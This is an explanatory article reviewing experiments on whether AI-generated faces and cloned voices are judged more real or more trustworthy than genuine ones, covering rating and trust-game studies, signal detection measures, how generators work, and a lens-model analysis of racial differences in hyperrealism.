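# When generated faces and voices seem more trustworthy than real ones

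## How people judge trustworthiness from faces and voices

Generated faces and voices are made by AI models, which can produce a portrait of someone who never existed or a recording of a sentence nobody spoke. Genuine ones are photographs or recordings of actual people. Psychologists have spent several years comparing how people respond to the two. In some experiments, participants took generated items for real more often than genuine ones, an effect researchers call hyperrealism, or rated them as more trustworthy. Other experiments found neither effect.

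Much of the confusion about these results comes from mixing up three different measurements. Experimenters can ask participants whether a person is real. They can also ask for a trustworthiness rating, which is a score for how trustworthy the person looks on a scale of 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. Or they can give participants money and see whether they entrust any of it to the person in the picture, which shows whether they act on their impression.

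A generated face or voice can score higher than a real one on one of these measures and not on the others. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that generated voices could sound as real as human recordings but no more real, yet listeners rated some of them as more trustworthy. A voice rated as more trustworthy may not receive more money, either. Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, recorded one man saying phrases like "Hello, it's me" in a cheerful tone and in a neutral one. Listeners rated the cheerful version 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral version 4.17. Eighty other people then heard one of the two versions while playing 20 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they chose how much of a 10-unit stake to give the speaker. That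 amount was tripled, and the "speaker" (a computer program) returned a share. In the first round, people gave the cheerful voice an average of 6.15 units and the neutral voice 5.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the whole game, the voice made no difference, and people invested according to how well their partner paid them back.

### First impressions

People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing the face for as little as 33 milliseconds, according to research reviewed in *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* (Marini, Sutherland and colleagues, 2026). The standard account of what those impressions contain comes from *The functional basis of face evaluation* (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008). Oosterhof and Todorov asked 55 people to describe photographs of emotionally neutral faces in their own words,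 sorted the descriptions into traits such as "attractive", "responsible" and "aggressive", and had 327 others score the faces on those traits. Scores on different traits were strongly correlated. For example, people who thought a face looked responsible tended to find it attractive too.

Oosterhof and Todorov applied principal components analysis, which finds the few dimensions that explain most of the variation in a set of correlated ratings. One dimension accounted for 63% of the variation and a second for 18%. The first ran broadly from bad to good, so they called it valence. Trustworthiness ratings correlated with it at 0.92, even when the analysis left those ratings out. The second tracked dominance. Most of the variation in how people judge a stranger's face therefore reflects whether the person seems to have good or bad intentions and whether they seem able to act on them.

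To find which features create these impressions, the two researchers built a computer model of face shape from laser scans and used it to exaggerate whatever made neutral faces look more or less trustworthy. With enough exaggeration, the more trustworthy faces began to look happy and the less trustworthy ones angry. Exaggerating dominance turned baby-faced features into mature, masculine ones. They suggest that people overgeneralise, reacting to a brow that happens to slope like a frown somewhat as they would to a real frown. That would explain why the judgements are so fast and why they may be wrong.

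People judge voices in much the same way. McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014), in *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, took clips of the word "hello", each about 390 milliseconds long, from recordings of 64 Scottish speakers. They asked 320 listeners to rate the voices, with each listener rating one trait out of ten. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation (88% for both men's and women's voices), and they lined up with trustworthiness (valence) and dominance. Pitch was one of the cues listeners used. Men with higher-pitched voices scored higher on valence, as did women whose pitch varied more within the word and fell towards its end.

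Two dimensions are probably too few. Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues note in *Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?* that later models add one for youthful attractiveness. But trustworthiness is still close to general liking, so in experiments on generated faces, anything that makes a face more pleasant may also raise its trustworthiness rating. This effect can be modest. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) paired job candidates' profiles with either real faces or generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. The chosen faces had averaged 5.75 on a seven-point attractiveness scale and the real faces 2.99, but the chosen faces were rated only slightly more trustworthy (a coefficient of 0.13, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.258).

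### How far raters agree

Both founding studies report very high agreement among raters. Oosterhof and Todorov give a Cronbach's alpha above 0.90, and McAleer and colleagues give values above 0.88, where 1 is perfect consistency. Alpha measures how stable a group's average rating is, so it can be high even when individual raters disagree a lot. Oosterhof and Todorov had about 22 raters per trait, and with that many, the standard formula gives an alpha of 0.90 when any two raters correlate at only about 0.29. A second group of 22 people would therefore rank the faces in nearly the same order, but two friends looking at the same profile picture might well differ. Sutherland and colleagues make the related point that models built from pooled ratings leave out substantial differences between observers.

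The same person's impression of a face can also shift depending on the face they saw just before. Marini and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and found that looking at the first face for one second moved the rating of the second towards it, while looking for nine seconds moved the rating away. The average shifts were under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, though the shift after a brief look reached 0.22 points when the first face was another version of the second.

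Culture is a larger source of variation. Gosetti and Jack (2026) point out in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* that findings on which faces look trustworthy or dominant are often based on young, White, male faces and Western raters. Only some features seem to look trustworthy everywhere. Western viewers tend to see a broad smile as a good sign, but in some East Asian settings it can suggest naivety or invite mistrust. Claims that generated faces look more trustworthy are therefore always relative to the people who rated them.

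### Whether the impressions are accurate

People who look trustworthy are, at best, very slightly more trustworthy. The most favourable summary, *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021), pooled the existing studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, the correlation between how trustworthy people looked and how they behaved was 0.14, so looks accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Across perceivers, accuracy was 0.27, with stronger results for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty or repaying money. Both figures differ reliably from zero, but Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

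Several laboratories have reported that people can pick out cooperative partners from photographs about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) questioned these results in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, partly because many of the studies reused one set of photographs and partly because the conditions for success differed between studies. In one study, people could judge men's faces but not women's when the hair was left in the picture, while in another they did better with women, and only when the hair was cropped out.

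Their own test used the trust game, which has the same structure as the investment game above. Thirty-one students in Zurich, the trustees, decided how much they would return if a stranger sent them 10 francs that the experimenters then tripled. Another group saw the trustees' photographs and decided whether to send the money. The 56 who saw unaltered photographs sent money more often to faces they rated as trustworthy, but the people they trusted did not return more than the others. Over 31 rounds they earned 257 francs on average. Sending money at random would have earned 260, and never sending any would have earned 310. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) found a similar result in Spain, in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*. Three hundred people, paid for each correct guess, tried to tell from photographs who had cooperated in an earlier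 game, and were right 50.8% of the time.

In theory, no facial feature should remain a reliable sign of honesty, because cheats who had the feature would profit from it and make it unreliable. Studies that use silent video or brief meetings have found that people judge trustworthiness somewhat better than chance. Lohse and colleagues attribute this to involuntary movements, which a still portrait leaves out. A generated portrait is the extreme case because it shows no real person, and the honesty that matters is that of whoever chose to use it.

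### From impression to action

People rely on faces to judge trustworthiness even though their accuracy is poor. With another 75 participants, Jaeger and colleagues used software to shift each trustee's face shape 30% of the way towards a trustworthy-looking or an untrustworthy-looking template. The odds that a participant would send money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy version. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, participants played 40 rounds with computer-made characters and invested 42% more when a character had the trustworthy version of its face, though the study had only 15 participants. Judging a face to be real may also affect behaviour. In *On the realness of people who do not exist*, Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to conform to faces they had judged real.

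Research on surgical masks during the COVID-19 pandemic may help explain why the cheerful voice earned nothing extra. In *How facemasks shape trust in social interactions*, Peng, Isoni and colleagues (2025) found that people in Britain rated masked faces as more trustworthy than the same faces without masks. When participants faced a single partner in a trust game with imaginary money, the mask made no difference to the amount they sent in either of two experiments. When they had to choose between a masked partner and an unmasked one, over 70% chose the masked partner. Impressions of trustworthiness seem to matter more when people are comparing partners.

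The other studies fit that reading. Knight and colleagues let each player hear only one voice, whereas the players who responded to faces saw dozens in a row. This can't be the whole explanation, because Knight and colleagues also removed accent and meaningful speech, either of which might have influenced players. Still, someone who gets a message from one stranger with one profile picture is more like a player who heard one voice, so ratings gathered from long series of faces may overstate how much that picture influences them.

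### Face space and averageness

A face may look trustworthy partly because it is ordinary. Face-space theory, a model from research on face recognition, treats every face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways in which faces differ. The centre is the average of the faces a person has encountered, and a face's averageness is its closeness to that centre. Typical faces lie near the centre among many similar ones, while distinctive faces lie further out and are easier to remember because there are few similar faces to confuse them with. Because the centre depends on experience, a face that is typical to one viewer may be less so to another who grew up among different people.

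Researchers can build such a space and measure distances in it. Oosterhof and Todorov used 50 dimensions of face shape. In a space with that many dimensions, almost nobody is near the middle, because nearly everyone is a little unusual in some respect. If faces varied independently along 50 dimensions, the typical distance from the centre would be about seven standard deviations (the square root of 50). A face at half that distance would look very ordinary, but hardly any real person would have one.

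Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, found that raters judged faces with more distinctive shapes as less trustworthy, while how masculine or feminine the shape was had no significant relation to the ratings. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that a generator could score well on trust by making faces that are closer to average than real ones. It is less settled whether averageness also makes a face look *real*. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, cite recent work in which averageness did not reliably predict how real generated faces seemed.

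### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator is shown both generated images and photographs, and estimates how likely each one is to be a photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until generated images and photographs become hard to tell apart. Engineers then discard the discriminator. Each new list of random numbers gives a new face, and a slightly altered list gives a slightly altered face. Nvidia's StyleGAN family works this way. Its training resembles the test in which psychologists ask people to tell generated faces from real ones, which may be one reason its faces do so well on that test.

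A diffusion model learns to remove noise, or random speckle, from images. In training, software adds increasing amounts of noise to a photograph, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each level. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise it estimates, often for dozens of steps, until an image is left. A written prompt guides every step. Adobe Firefly, which supplied the generated faces for Ivory and colleagues, is a diffusion model.

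One common design for voice-cloning systems has three parts. An encoder condenses a recording of the target speaker into a list of numbers that captures the sound of the voice. A second network uses that list and a written sentence to predict a spectrogram of the spoken sentence, which is a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment. A third network converts the spectrogram into audio. Lavan and colleagues made clones of particular speakers with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of recordings per person. For generic voices, which imitate nobody in particular, they chose only a gender, an age band and an accent.

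None of these systems aims for the average, and a perfect one would reproduce the full variety of its training data. Real ones tend to miss in a particular direction. A model sees ordinary jawlines far more often than odd ones, so it learns the ordinary ones better and may skip the odd ones altogether. The settings that people use to get clean results add to the pull. With StyleGAN, users commonly apply "truncation", which moves each face towards the average face by a fixed proportion:

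w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the face's position in the model's internal space, w̄ is the average position, and ψ is a number the user picks. At ψ = 0.7, every face is 70% as far from the average as it would otherwise be. Diffusion models have a setting called guidance, which strengthens whatever fits the prompt but reduces variety. A voice clone made from a short sample has to fill the gaps with what the model learned from other speakers, which can smooth away the original speaker's quirks.

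Some generators may not show this drift, though. When Ivory and colleagues asked how much each face would stand out in a crowd, participants rated the Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 versus 3.05 out of 5).

### Sensitivity and response bias

Counting correct answers is a poor way to measure whether people can tell generated items from genuine ones. Someone who answers "real" every time gets every genuine face right and scores 50% on a balanced set without noticing any difference. Signal detection theory measures performance with two numbers. It assumes that each item gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of realness, and that the viewer answers "real" when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the typical impressions from genuine and generated items. Response bias, written c, is where the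 viewer sets the threshold.

Let H be the share of genuine items that people call real, and F the share of generated items that they call real. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.52. In an invented experiment, participants call 50% of the genuine faces and 70% of the generated faces real. Sensitivity is z(0.50) − z(0.70) = 0 − 0.52 = −0.52. Zero would mean that people could not tell the two apart. A negative value means that they detect a difference but interpret it backwards. Here, the generated faces seem more real than the genuine ones by about half a standard deviation, which is hyperrealism. Response bias is −½ (0 + 0.52) = −0.26. The negative value means that participants lean towards "real", with a threshold about a quarter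 of a standard deviation lower than that of a viewer with no leaning.

Ivory and colleagues asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge whether 40 faces and 40 voices were real. Half of each set was generated, and participants saw or heard each item once. They called about 74% of the genuine faces and 43% of the generated faces real. Averaged over participants, d′ (the ability to tell real from generated) was 0.85 and c (the bias toward one answer) was −0.24. Voices were much harder. People accepted 56% of the genuine voices and 49% of the clones, for a d′ of 0.20 and a c of −0.07. Accuracy was 65% for faces and 54% for voices. A warning that only makes people more suspicious will shift c but not d′.

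### Why people lean towards "real"

In both tasks, c was below zero. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain how people respond to lies, offers a reason. It holds that people assume what they see and hear is authentic until something triggers doubt. On this view, viewers normally accept a portrait as genuine without considering whether it is.

Asking participants whether an item is real or generated alerts them to the possibility of fakes. Ivory and colleagues told participants that some items were generated and trained them on labelled examples, yet participants still leaned towards judging items real. The researchers suspect that such experiments understate how readily people accept generated material when nobody has warned them. The same problem affects trustworthiness ratings, since a rater looking for fakes may mark down anything that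 seems slightly off. Lavan and colleagues addressed this by having listeners rate all 80 voices for trustworthiness and dominance before telling them that some of the voices were generated.

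## The 2022 experiment that found generated faces more trustworthy

Much of the research on how trustworthy generated faces look goes back to Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They were interested in fake profile pictures. Before the 2020 US presidential election, a 17-year-old had invented a candidate for Congress and given him a face from a website that produces generated portraits, and Twitter verified the account. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested whether people could tell such faces from real ones. In a separate experiment, they asked how trustworthy the faces looked. (They also tried training people to spot the fakes, which raised accuracy only to 59%.)

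### Choosing and matching the faces

The generated faces came from Nvidia's StyleGAN2 model. The researchers selected 400 of them, with a range of ages and 50 for each combination of gender and four racial groups (Black, East Asian, South Asian and White).

The researchers then matched each generated face with a photograph of a real one, using a method described in an early report, *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). A neural network reduced every face to a short list of numbers meant to capture what people notice about it. For each generated face, the researchers found the photographs with the most similar lists in Flickr-Faces-HQ, the portrait collection Nvidia had used to train StyleGAN2. They chose one of these by hand, passing over photographs with busy backgrounds or other people in the frame. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*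 (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026), which reused the images, adds that the researchers had also screened out generated faces with obvious signs of being artificial.

Unselected images from StyleGAN2 would include some with visible flaws, which would probably score worse. The results therefore apply more to someone who looks through many generated portraits and keeps a good one, as a fraudster would, than to the model's typical output. Matching probably had the opposite effect, because the photographs were the ones that most resembled the generated faces, and a random set might have differed from them more.

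### Telling them apart

In the first experiment, 315 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a short tutorial with examples of real and generated faces. They then judged 128 faces as real or generated, one at a time and with no time limit. Half were generated, though the participants didn't know the proportion. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were least accurate on White faces.

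Sensitivity (d′) was −0.09, and response bias (beta, where 1 means no leaning either way) was 0.99. These figures imply that participants called about 52% of the generated faces and 48% of the photographs real. Out of 64 of each, a typical person would have judged 33 generated faces and 31 photographs to be real. This is hyperrealism in the strict sense, but the difference is only two faces. The more important finding is that people could not tell the two kinds apart.

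### Rating their trustworthiness

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited another 223 people on Mechanical Turk. They briefly introduced the study as being about the trustworthiness of faces, so participants had no obvious reason to look for fakes. Each rated 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), again without a time limit.

The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The researchers describe this as a 7.7% difference, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the averages would be 3.82 and 3.48, and the difference would be nearly 10%. The gap of 0.34 points is easier to interpret. Raters would produce about the same gap if they gave one extra point to every third generated face and scored the rest the same as their matches.

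Nightingale and Farid (2022) report a t-value of 14.6 in *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, a conference summary of this experiment. A value that high makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the preference. With 223 participants, it also implies that about 84% of them rated the generated faces as more trustworthy on average, assuming that the size of the gap followed a bell curve across participants.

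The effect is fairly small, though a small effect can still be reliable and widespread. The researchers give a standardised effect size (d) of 0.49, meaning the gap was about half a standard deviation, so the standard deviation must be about 0.7 points. That is too narrow for individual answers on a seven-point scale, so it presumably describes averages. If it is the spread of the faces' average scores, a randomly chosen generated face would have a higher average than a randomly chosen real one about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

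Individual ratings vary more than averages do, so the odds are closer to even when one person looks at the two faces. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is a guess but an ordinary value for such scales, the generated face would be rated higher about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

A face's gender made a bigger difference to its trustworthiness rating than whether it was real or generated. Women's faces averaged 4.94 and men's 4.36, a gap of 0.58.

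### Smiles and average faces

The result surprised the researchers. Benjamin Balas and Jonathan Pacella had found in 2017 that people trusted artificial faces less than real ones, although they used an earlier generation of images.

Smiling probably doesn't explain why the generated faces seemed more trustworthy. People rate smiling faces as more trustworthy, but Nightingale and Farid found that about 66% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 59% of the generated ones.

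They suggested instead that generated faces look more like the average face, which people tend to trust. Ivory and Nightingale later tested this idea on the same images, plus 400 faces from Adobe Firefly. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points along the lips and jaw. The researchers aligned the faces, scaled them to the same size, and averaged the landmark positions of the real faces for each of the eight combinations of gender and race. They then measured how far every face was from its group's average.

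The StyleGAN2 faces were closer to the average than the real ones, by about half a standard deviation. Among the StyleGAN2 faces, being closer to the average was linked to higher trustworthiness ratings in five of the eight groups, and the link was strongest for White women. Among the real faces, this was true only for Black women and Black men, and East Asian men closer to the average got lower ratings.

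Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much averageness could explain. Averaged over the eight groups, StyleGAN2 faces scored about 0.29 points higher for each standard deviation closer to the average, and real faces about 0.07 points higher. Half a standard deviation would then add between 0.03 and 0.15 points, less than half of the gap between generated and real faces. This estimate covers only the geometry of the face, as measured by landmarks. It leaves out skin texture, lighting and hair, any of which could make a portrait look more ordinary or more pleasant.

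### Attractiveness as a rival explanation

Generated faces might seem trustworthy because they are good-looking. Image generators tend to produce attractive people even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, researchers gave 27 generators simple prompts for people in ordinary jobs, such as nurses, cooks and lawyers, with no mention of looks. Then 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of the results alongside photographs. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the generated images scored higher than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

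Those generators work from written prompts, unlike StyleGAN2, but the same seems to be true of GANs. Before their main experiments, Tucciarelli and colleagues had separate groups rate the faces, and the GAN faces were rated more attractive than the real ones.

For *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) took 32 photographs of White adults from the Chicago Face Database, a standard research collection, and used a commercial website to generate a face resembling each one. They turned all 64 images grey and cropped them to an oval that left out the hair. Their 54 participants rated the generated faces 4.58 out of 7 for attractiveness on average, and the real faces 3.55. Neither hairstyles nor colour can explain this gap, which was three times as large as the trustworthiness gap in Nightingale and Farid's experiment.

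The same participants then took a surprise memory test, in which they had to pick which of two faces they had seen before. They were right 72.9% of the time when the correct answer was a generated face and 66.6% when it was a real one. Much of this difference may come from a habit of choosing generated faces rather than from remembering them better. When a pair contained one face of each kind, participants picked the generated one about 61% of the time, although it was the right answer only half the time. They were also right less often when both faces were generated (65.5%) than when both were real (74.8%). One explanation is that generated faces resemble each other and feel familiar, as face-space theory would predict for average faces. Familiarity could also raise trustworthiness ratings, although Sulimani and colleagues did not ask about trust.

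None of this shows that attractiveness *causes* the trustworthiness gap. If it did, generated faces chosen for their looks should be trusted much more than ordinary photographs. The most relevant evidence comes from a hiring experiment in the beauty-bias research, in which 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer-service job. The researchers kept the applicants' written qualifications the same and varied their pictures. Some participants saw eight profiles with photographs of real people, others saw the same photographs after light retouching, and others saw the attractive generated faces.

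Participants rated those generated faces only 0.13 points more trustworthy than far less attractive real ones (P = 0.047, just inside the usual threshold for significance). That is less than half the 0.34-point gap in the 2022 experiment, where the researchers had not chosen faces for their looks. Participants also rated the applicants with generated faces 0.16 points more hireable. They would have interviewed 84.8% of them, compared with 82.5% of those with real faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

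This is only moderate evidence that attractiveness isn't the whole explanation. Participants who could read about an applicant's qualifications had less need to judge by the face, which may have reduced any effect of looks. None of these experiments compared generated and real faces that raters find equally attractive, which would be a better test.

Tucciarelli and colleagues found that, overall, participants judged GAN faces to be real more often than they did real faces, but the more attractive a face was, the less likely they were to judge it real. What makes people trust a generated face may therefore differ from what makes them think it is real.

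### The effect on the real faces

The hiring experiment also raises a question about how to read the 2022 result. Every participant saw the same twelve applicants with photographs of real people, mixed in with the profiles described above. Participants who had been seeing attractive generated faces rated these twelve 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness than those who had been seeing ordinary photographs, and would have interviewed fewer of them (72.5% compared with 77.4%). Retouched photographs had no such effect.

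The generated faces reduced trust in the real applicants by slightly more than they gained themselves. The researchers can't say why, because the generated faces differed from the photographs in polish, regularity and demographic mix as well as attractiveness, and the retouching was too mild to be a fair comparison.

In Nightingale and Farid's third experiment, every participant rated generated and real faces in one mixed series. If seeing generated faces makes people rate real faces lower, part of the 0.34-point gap may be due to this mixing. An experiment in which each participant saw only one kind of face would show how much. The mixed series is arguably more realistic for a social network where generated and real profile pictures appear side by side.

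### Replications

In 2026, Alexis McGuire, a doctoral student at Lancaster, and four co-authors, including Nightingale and Farid, repeated the rating experiment with new participants and 96 faces in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*. Real faces averaged 4.03 and StyleGAN2 faces 4.36, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. The 0.33 gap is almost exactly the same as in the original experiment. Faces from a diffusion model, which the earlier experiment had not included, averaged 4.70, higher than both.

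The new ratings of both real and StyleGAN2 faces were about 0.45 points lower than in 2022, a bigger difference than the 2022 gap between the two types of face. The raters may have been less generous, or the diffusion faces may have made the others seem less trustworthy by comparison. Either way, only differences between scores within the same study are worth comparing.

The replication is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one group of raters. It is weaker evidence about generated faces in general, because both studies used real and StyleGAN2 images from the same two sets of 400, and some of the same researchers ran both. Any peculiarity of those images, such as one caused by how the researchers screened and matched them, carries over to the replication.

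*The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* examined a survey method that uses pictures of strangers to measure how trusting a respondent is. It compared five sets of faces, one of them generated. Scores were similar for every set except one of "low-trust" faces, which scored lower. This is only partly a failure to replicate the 2022 finding, because the method is meant to measure the respondent rather than the face, and its designers would want small differences between pictures not to affect the scores. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of generated faces is small enough to disappear when researchers measure trust in another way.

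### Whether people act on it

People risk nothing by rating a face, so it matters more whether they would risk anything on a generated one. The trust game run by Jaeger and colleagues can't show whether they would, because both versions of each face were altered photographs of the same real person.

If people do trust generated faces with more money, the difference is likely to be hard to detect. Knight and colleagues' cheerful voice scored 1.12 points higher than the neutral one, but in the first round players gave it only 0.45 more units from a stake of 10. At the same rate, the 0.34-point gap between generated and real faces would add about 0.14 units. Voices and faces may not work alike, but a money game with a few dozen players would probably miss an effect that small.

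Tucciarelli and colleagues tested whether people take advice from a face. They showed 54 participants a face, then 200 copies of the letter A scattered on a screen for four seconds. Above the letters was an estimate of how many there were, supposedly from the person in the picture. Participants then had ten seconds to give their own estimate, and the researchers measured how closely it followed the advice.

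Faces were more persuasive when participants had judged them to be real, and whether they were actually generated made no difference. Because these judgements were not randomly assigned, some other quality of a face could have made it both more believable and more persuasive. In a further experiment, telling people that generated faces were present reduced their trust.

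## Why generated White faces were judged human more often than photographs

Nightingale and Farid's participants were least accurate on White faces, but the researchers didn't look into why. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same 315 people's answers, separating the White faces from the rest. Participants had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the photographs of White people. Sensitivity (d′) for White faces was −0.59, a clear case of hyperrealism. For Black, East Asian and South Asian faces taken together, participants judged 50.5% of the generated faces and 51.3% of the photographs to be human, about what guessing would produce.

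Only a quarter of the faces were White, which is why the effect was hard to see in the original averages. Over all the faces, the new figures work out at about 55% for generated ones and 52% for photographs. (Both are a little higher than the 52% and 48% that the published d′ and beta imply. Beta stays close to 1 whenever d′ is close to zero, so it can't reveal a mild lean towards "real".)

### The effect in a new sample

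Miller and colleagues then ran the test again with 124 new participants and the 200 White faces from the 2022 set, half of which were generated. Because people tend to process faces of their own race better, the researchers recruited only White Americans, aged 18 to 50. Each participant saw 100 faces, either all men or all women, and decided without a time limit whether each one showed a real person.

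Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human, for a d′ of −0.49. They were right about 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The effect was stronger for men's faces (70.9% of generated faces against 50.8% of photographs) than for women's (60.7% against 51.4%). Four of the five faces that participants most often judged human were generated, including a woman's face that 93% of them judged human, and four of the five that they most often judged generated were photographs.

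The second sample makes it unlikely that the first result was due to chance in who took part. But both groups saw the same images, so something peculiar about those images could still explain the result.

### The training set

Miller and colleagues hand-sorted 1,046 photographs chosen at random from StyleGAN2's training set and classified 69% as White. They argue that a generator learns common patterns best, so its White faces should be closest to the typical face.

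Having more White faces to learn from could explain why generated White faces look as convincing as photographs, but not why they look more convincing. The generator must also have changed something, and Miller and colleagues think it left out many of the unusual features that make real people stand out.

They didn't test this link directly. They collected detailed ratings only for White faces, so they couldn't check whether generated White faces were more typical of their group than generated Black or Asian faces were of theirs. To test it, they propose training one GAN on equal numbers of faces from each race and others on a single race each, then comparing the results. They also point out that flawed images can't explain the racial gap, because Nightingale and Farid screened the faces of every group by the same criteria.

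The effect might depend on the viewers as well as the generator. Ivory and colleagues suggest that hyperrealism may appear only when generated faces closely match the faces a viewer knows best. About 73% of Nightingale and Farid's participants were White, so White faces would have been the most familiar to most of them. Miller and colleagues checked whether White participants showed a larger effect than the others and found no significant difference. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out. They note that skill at perceiving faces depends on which faces people saw in early life, and many non-White Americans will have grown up seeing many White faces.

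### The lens model

If people consistently take generated faces for real, the two kinds of face must differ visibly, and people must be misreading the difference. To find out what they misread, Miller and colleagues used a lens model, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. In this model, visible cues are the lens through which a person judges whether a face is real or generated. A person will judge badly by relying on a cue that has little to do with the truth, and worse by reading a cue backwards, like a shopper who avoids green melons when the green ones are the sweetest.

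The researchers first chose 14 cues, based on face-space theory and participants' own accounts of how they had judged the faces. Participants most often mentioned particular features such as eyes and teeth, followed by image quality, skin and symmetry. One participant, quoted in Miller and colleagues' *Supplemental Materials*, assumed that pictures of children must be generated because researchers were unlikely to use real ones.

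To measure the cues, the researchers then had another 610 people rate the same 200 faces from 0 to 100. Each person rated a single cue, answering a question such as "How proportional is this face?" At least 20 people rated each face on each cue, and the researchers averaged their scores. The raters didn't know that any of the faces were generated, and the researchers dropped 44 people who had guessed.

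The analysis itself has three steps:

1. For each cue, calculate how much generated faces and photographs differ on it. Brunswik's term for this is cue validity.
2. Calculate how much the cue counted in the first group's judgements, holding the other 13 cues constant. This is cue utilisation.
3. Multiply the two. The product estimates how far the cue pushed people towards judging generated faces real, or away from it.

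Raters gave the generated faces an average of 71 for how well proportioned they looked and the photographs 50. On a standardised scale, where 0 means no relationship, that difference is 0.81. The weight people gave to proportion when judging a face human was 0.58. Multiplying the two gives 0.47, a strong push towards mistaking generated faces for human ones.

The table gives the results for ten of the cues. The signs here are arranged so that a positive number in the last column means the cue made generated faces seem more real. (Miller and colleagues use the opposite signs.)

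| Cue | Difference (positive = stronger in generated faces) | Weight (positive = taken as a sign of a real person) | Push towards judging generated faces real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Familiar | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Memorable | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Attractive | 0.54 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Symmetrical | 0.68 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | 0.56 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
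| Distinctive | −0.68 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| Image quality | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Smooth skin | 0.11 | −0.56 | −0.06 |
| Alive in the eyes | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Generated faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than photographs, and people mistook these qualities for signs of a real person. Generated faces also scored higher on attractiveness, symmetry and lighting, but people were rightly more suspicious of faces with high scores on these. Tucciarelli and colleagues had already found that people were less likely to judge attractive faces real.

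Participants made almost no use of distinctiveness, although it was one of the largest differences between generated faces and photographs. They also largely ignored image quality. Smooth skin was among the cues that influenced their judgments most, but the two kinds of face hardly differed on it, so it didn't help participants tell them apart. Its usefulness may depend on the generator. With Adobe Firefly faces, Ivory and colleagues found that people who said they relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate.

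The misread cues together pushed people towards judging generated faces real by 0.67, and the correctly read cues pushed them the other way by 0.37. Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that the cues explain a little under half of the hyperrealism effect, although they write that the cues explain most of it. The total effect is 0.41, and 0.22 of it remains after the model takes all 14 cues into account. By this calculation, something unmeasured accounts for the remainder.

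The weights are also hard to interpret because cues such as proportion and symmetry, which the model gives opposite signs, probably overlap a good deal, and the weight of an overlapping cue can shift depending on which others are in the model. In addition, a rater who calls a face "proportional" may only mean that it looks like a normal human face, which is close to the judgement the researchers were trying to explain.

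### What a classifier did with the same ratings

People performed badly on these faces even though the information they needed was visible. Miller and colleagues gave the averaged ratings on all 14 cues to a random forest, a program that classifies by majority vote among many decision trees. They trained it on nine tenths of the faces and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until it had classified every face. It got 94% right, misclassifying seven of the 100 generated faces and five of the 100 photographs.

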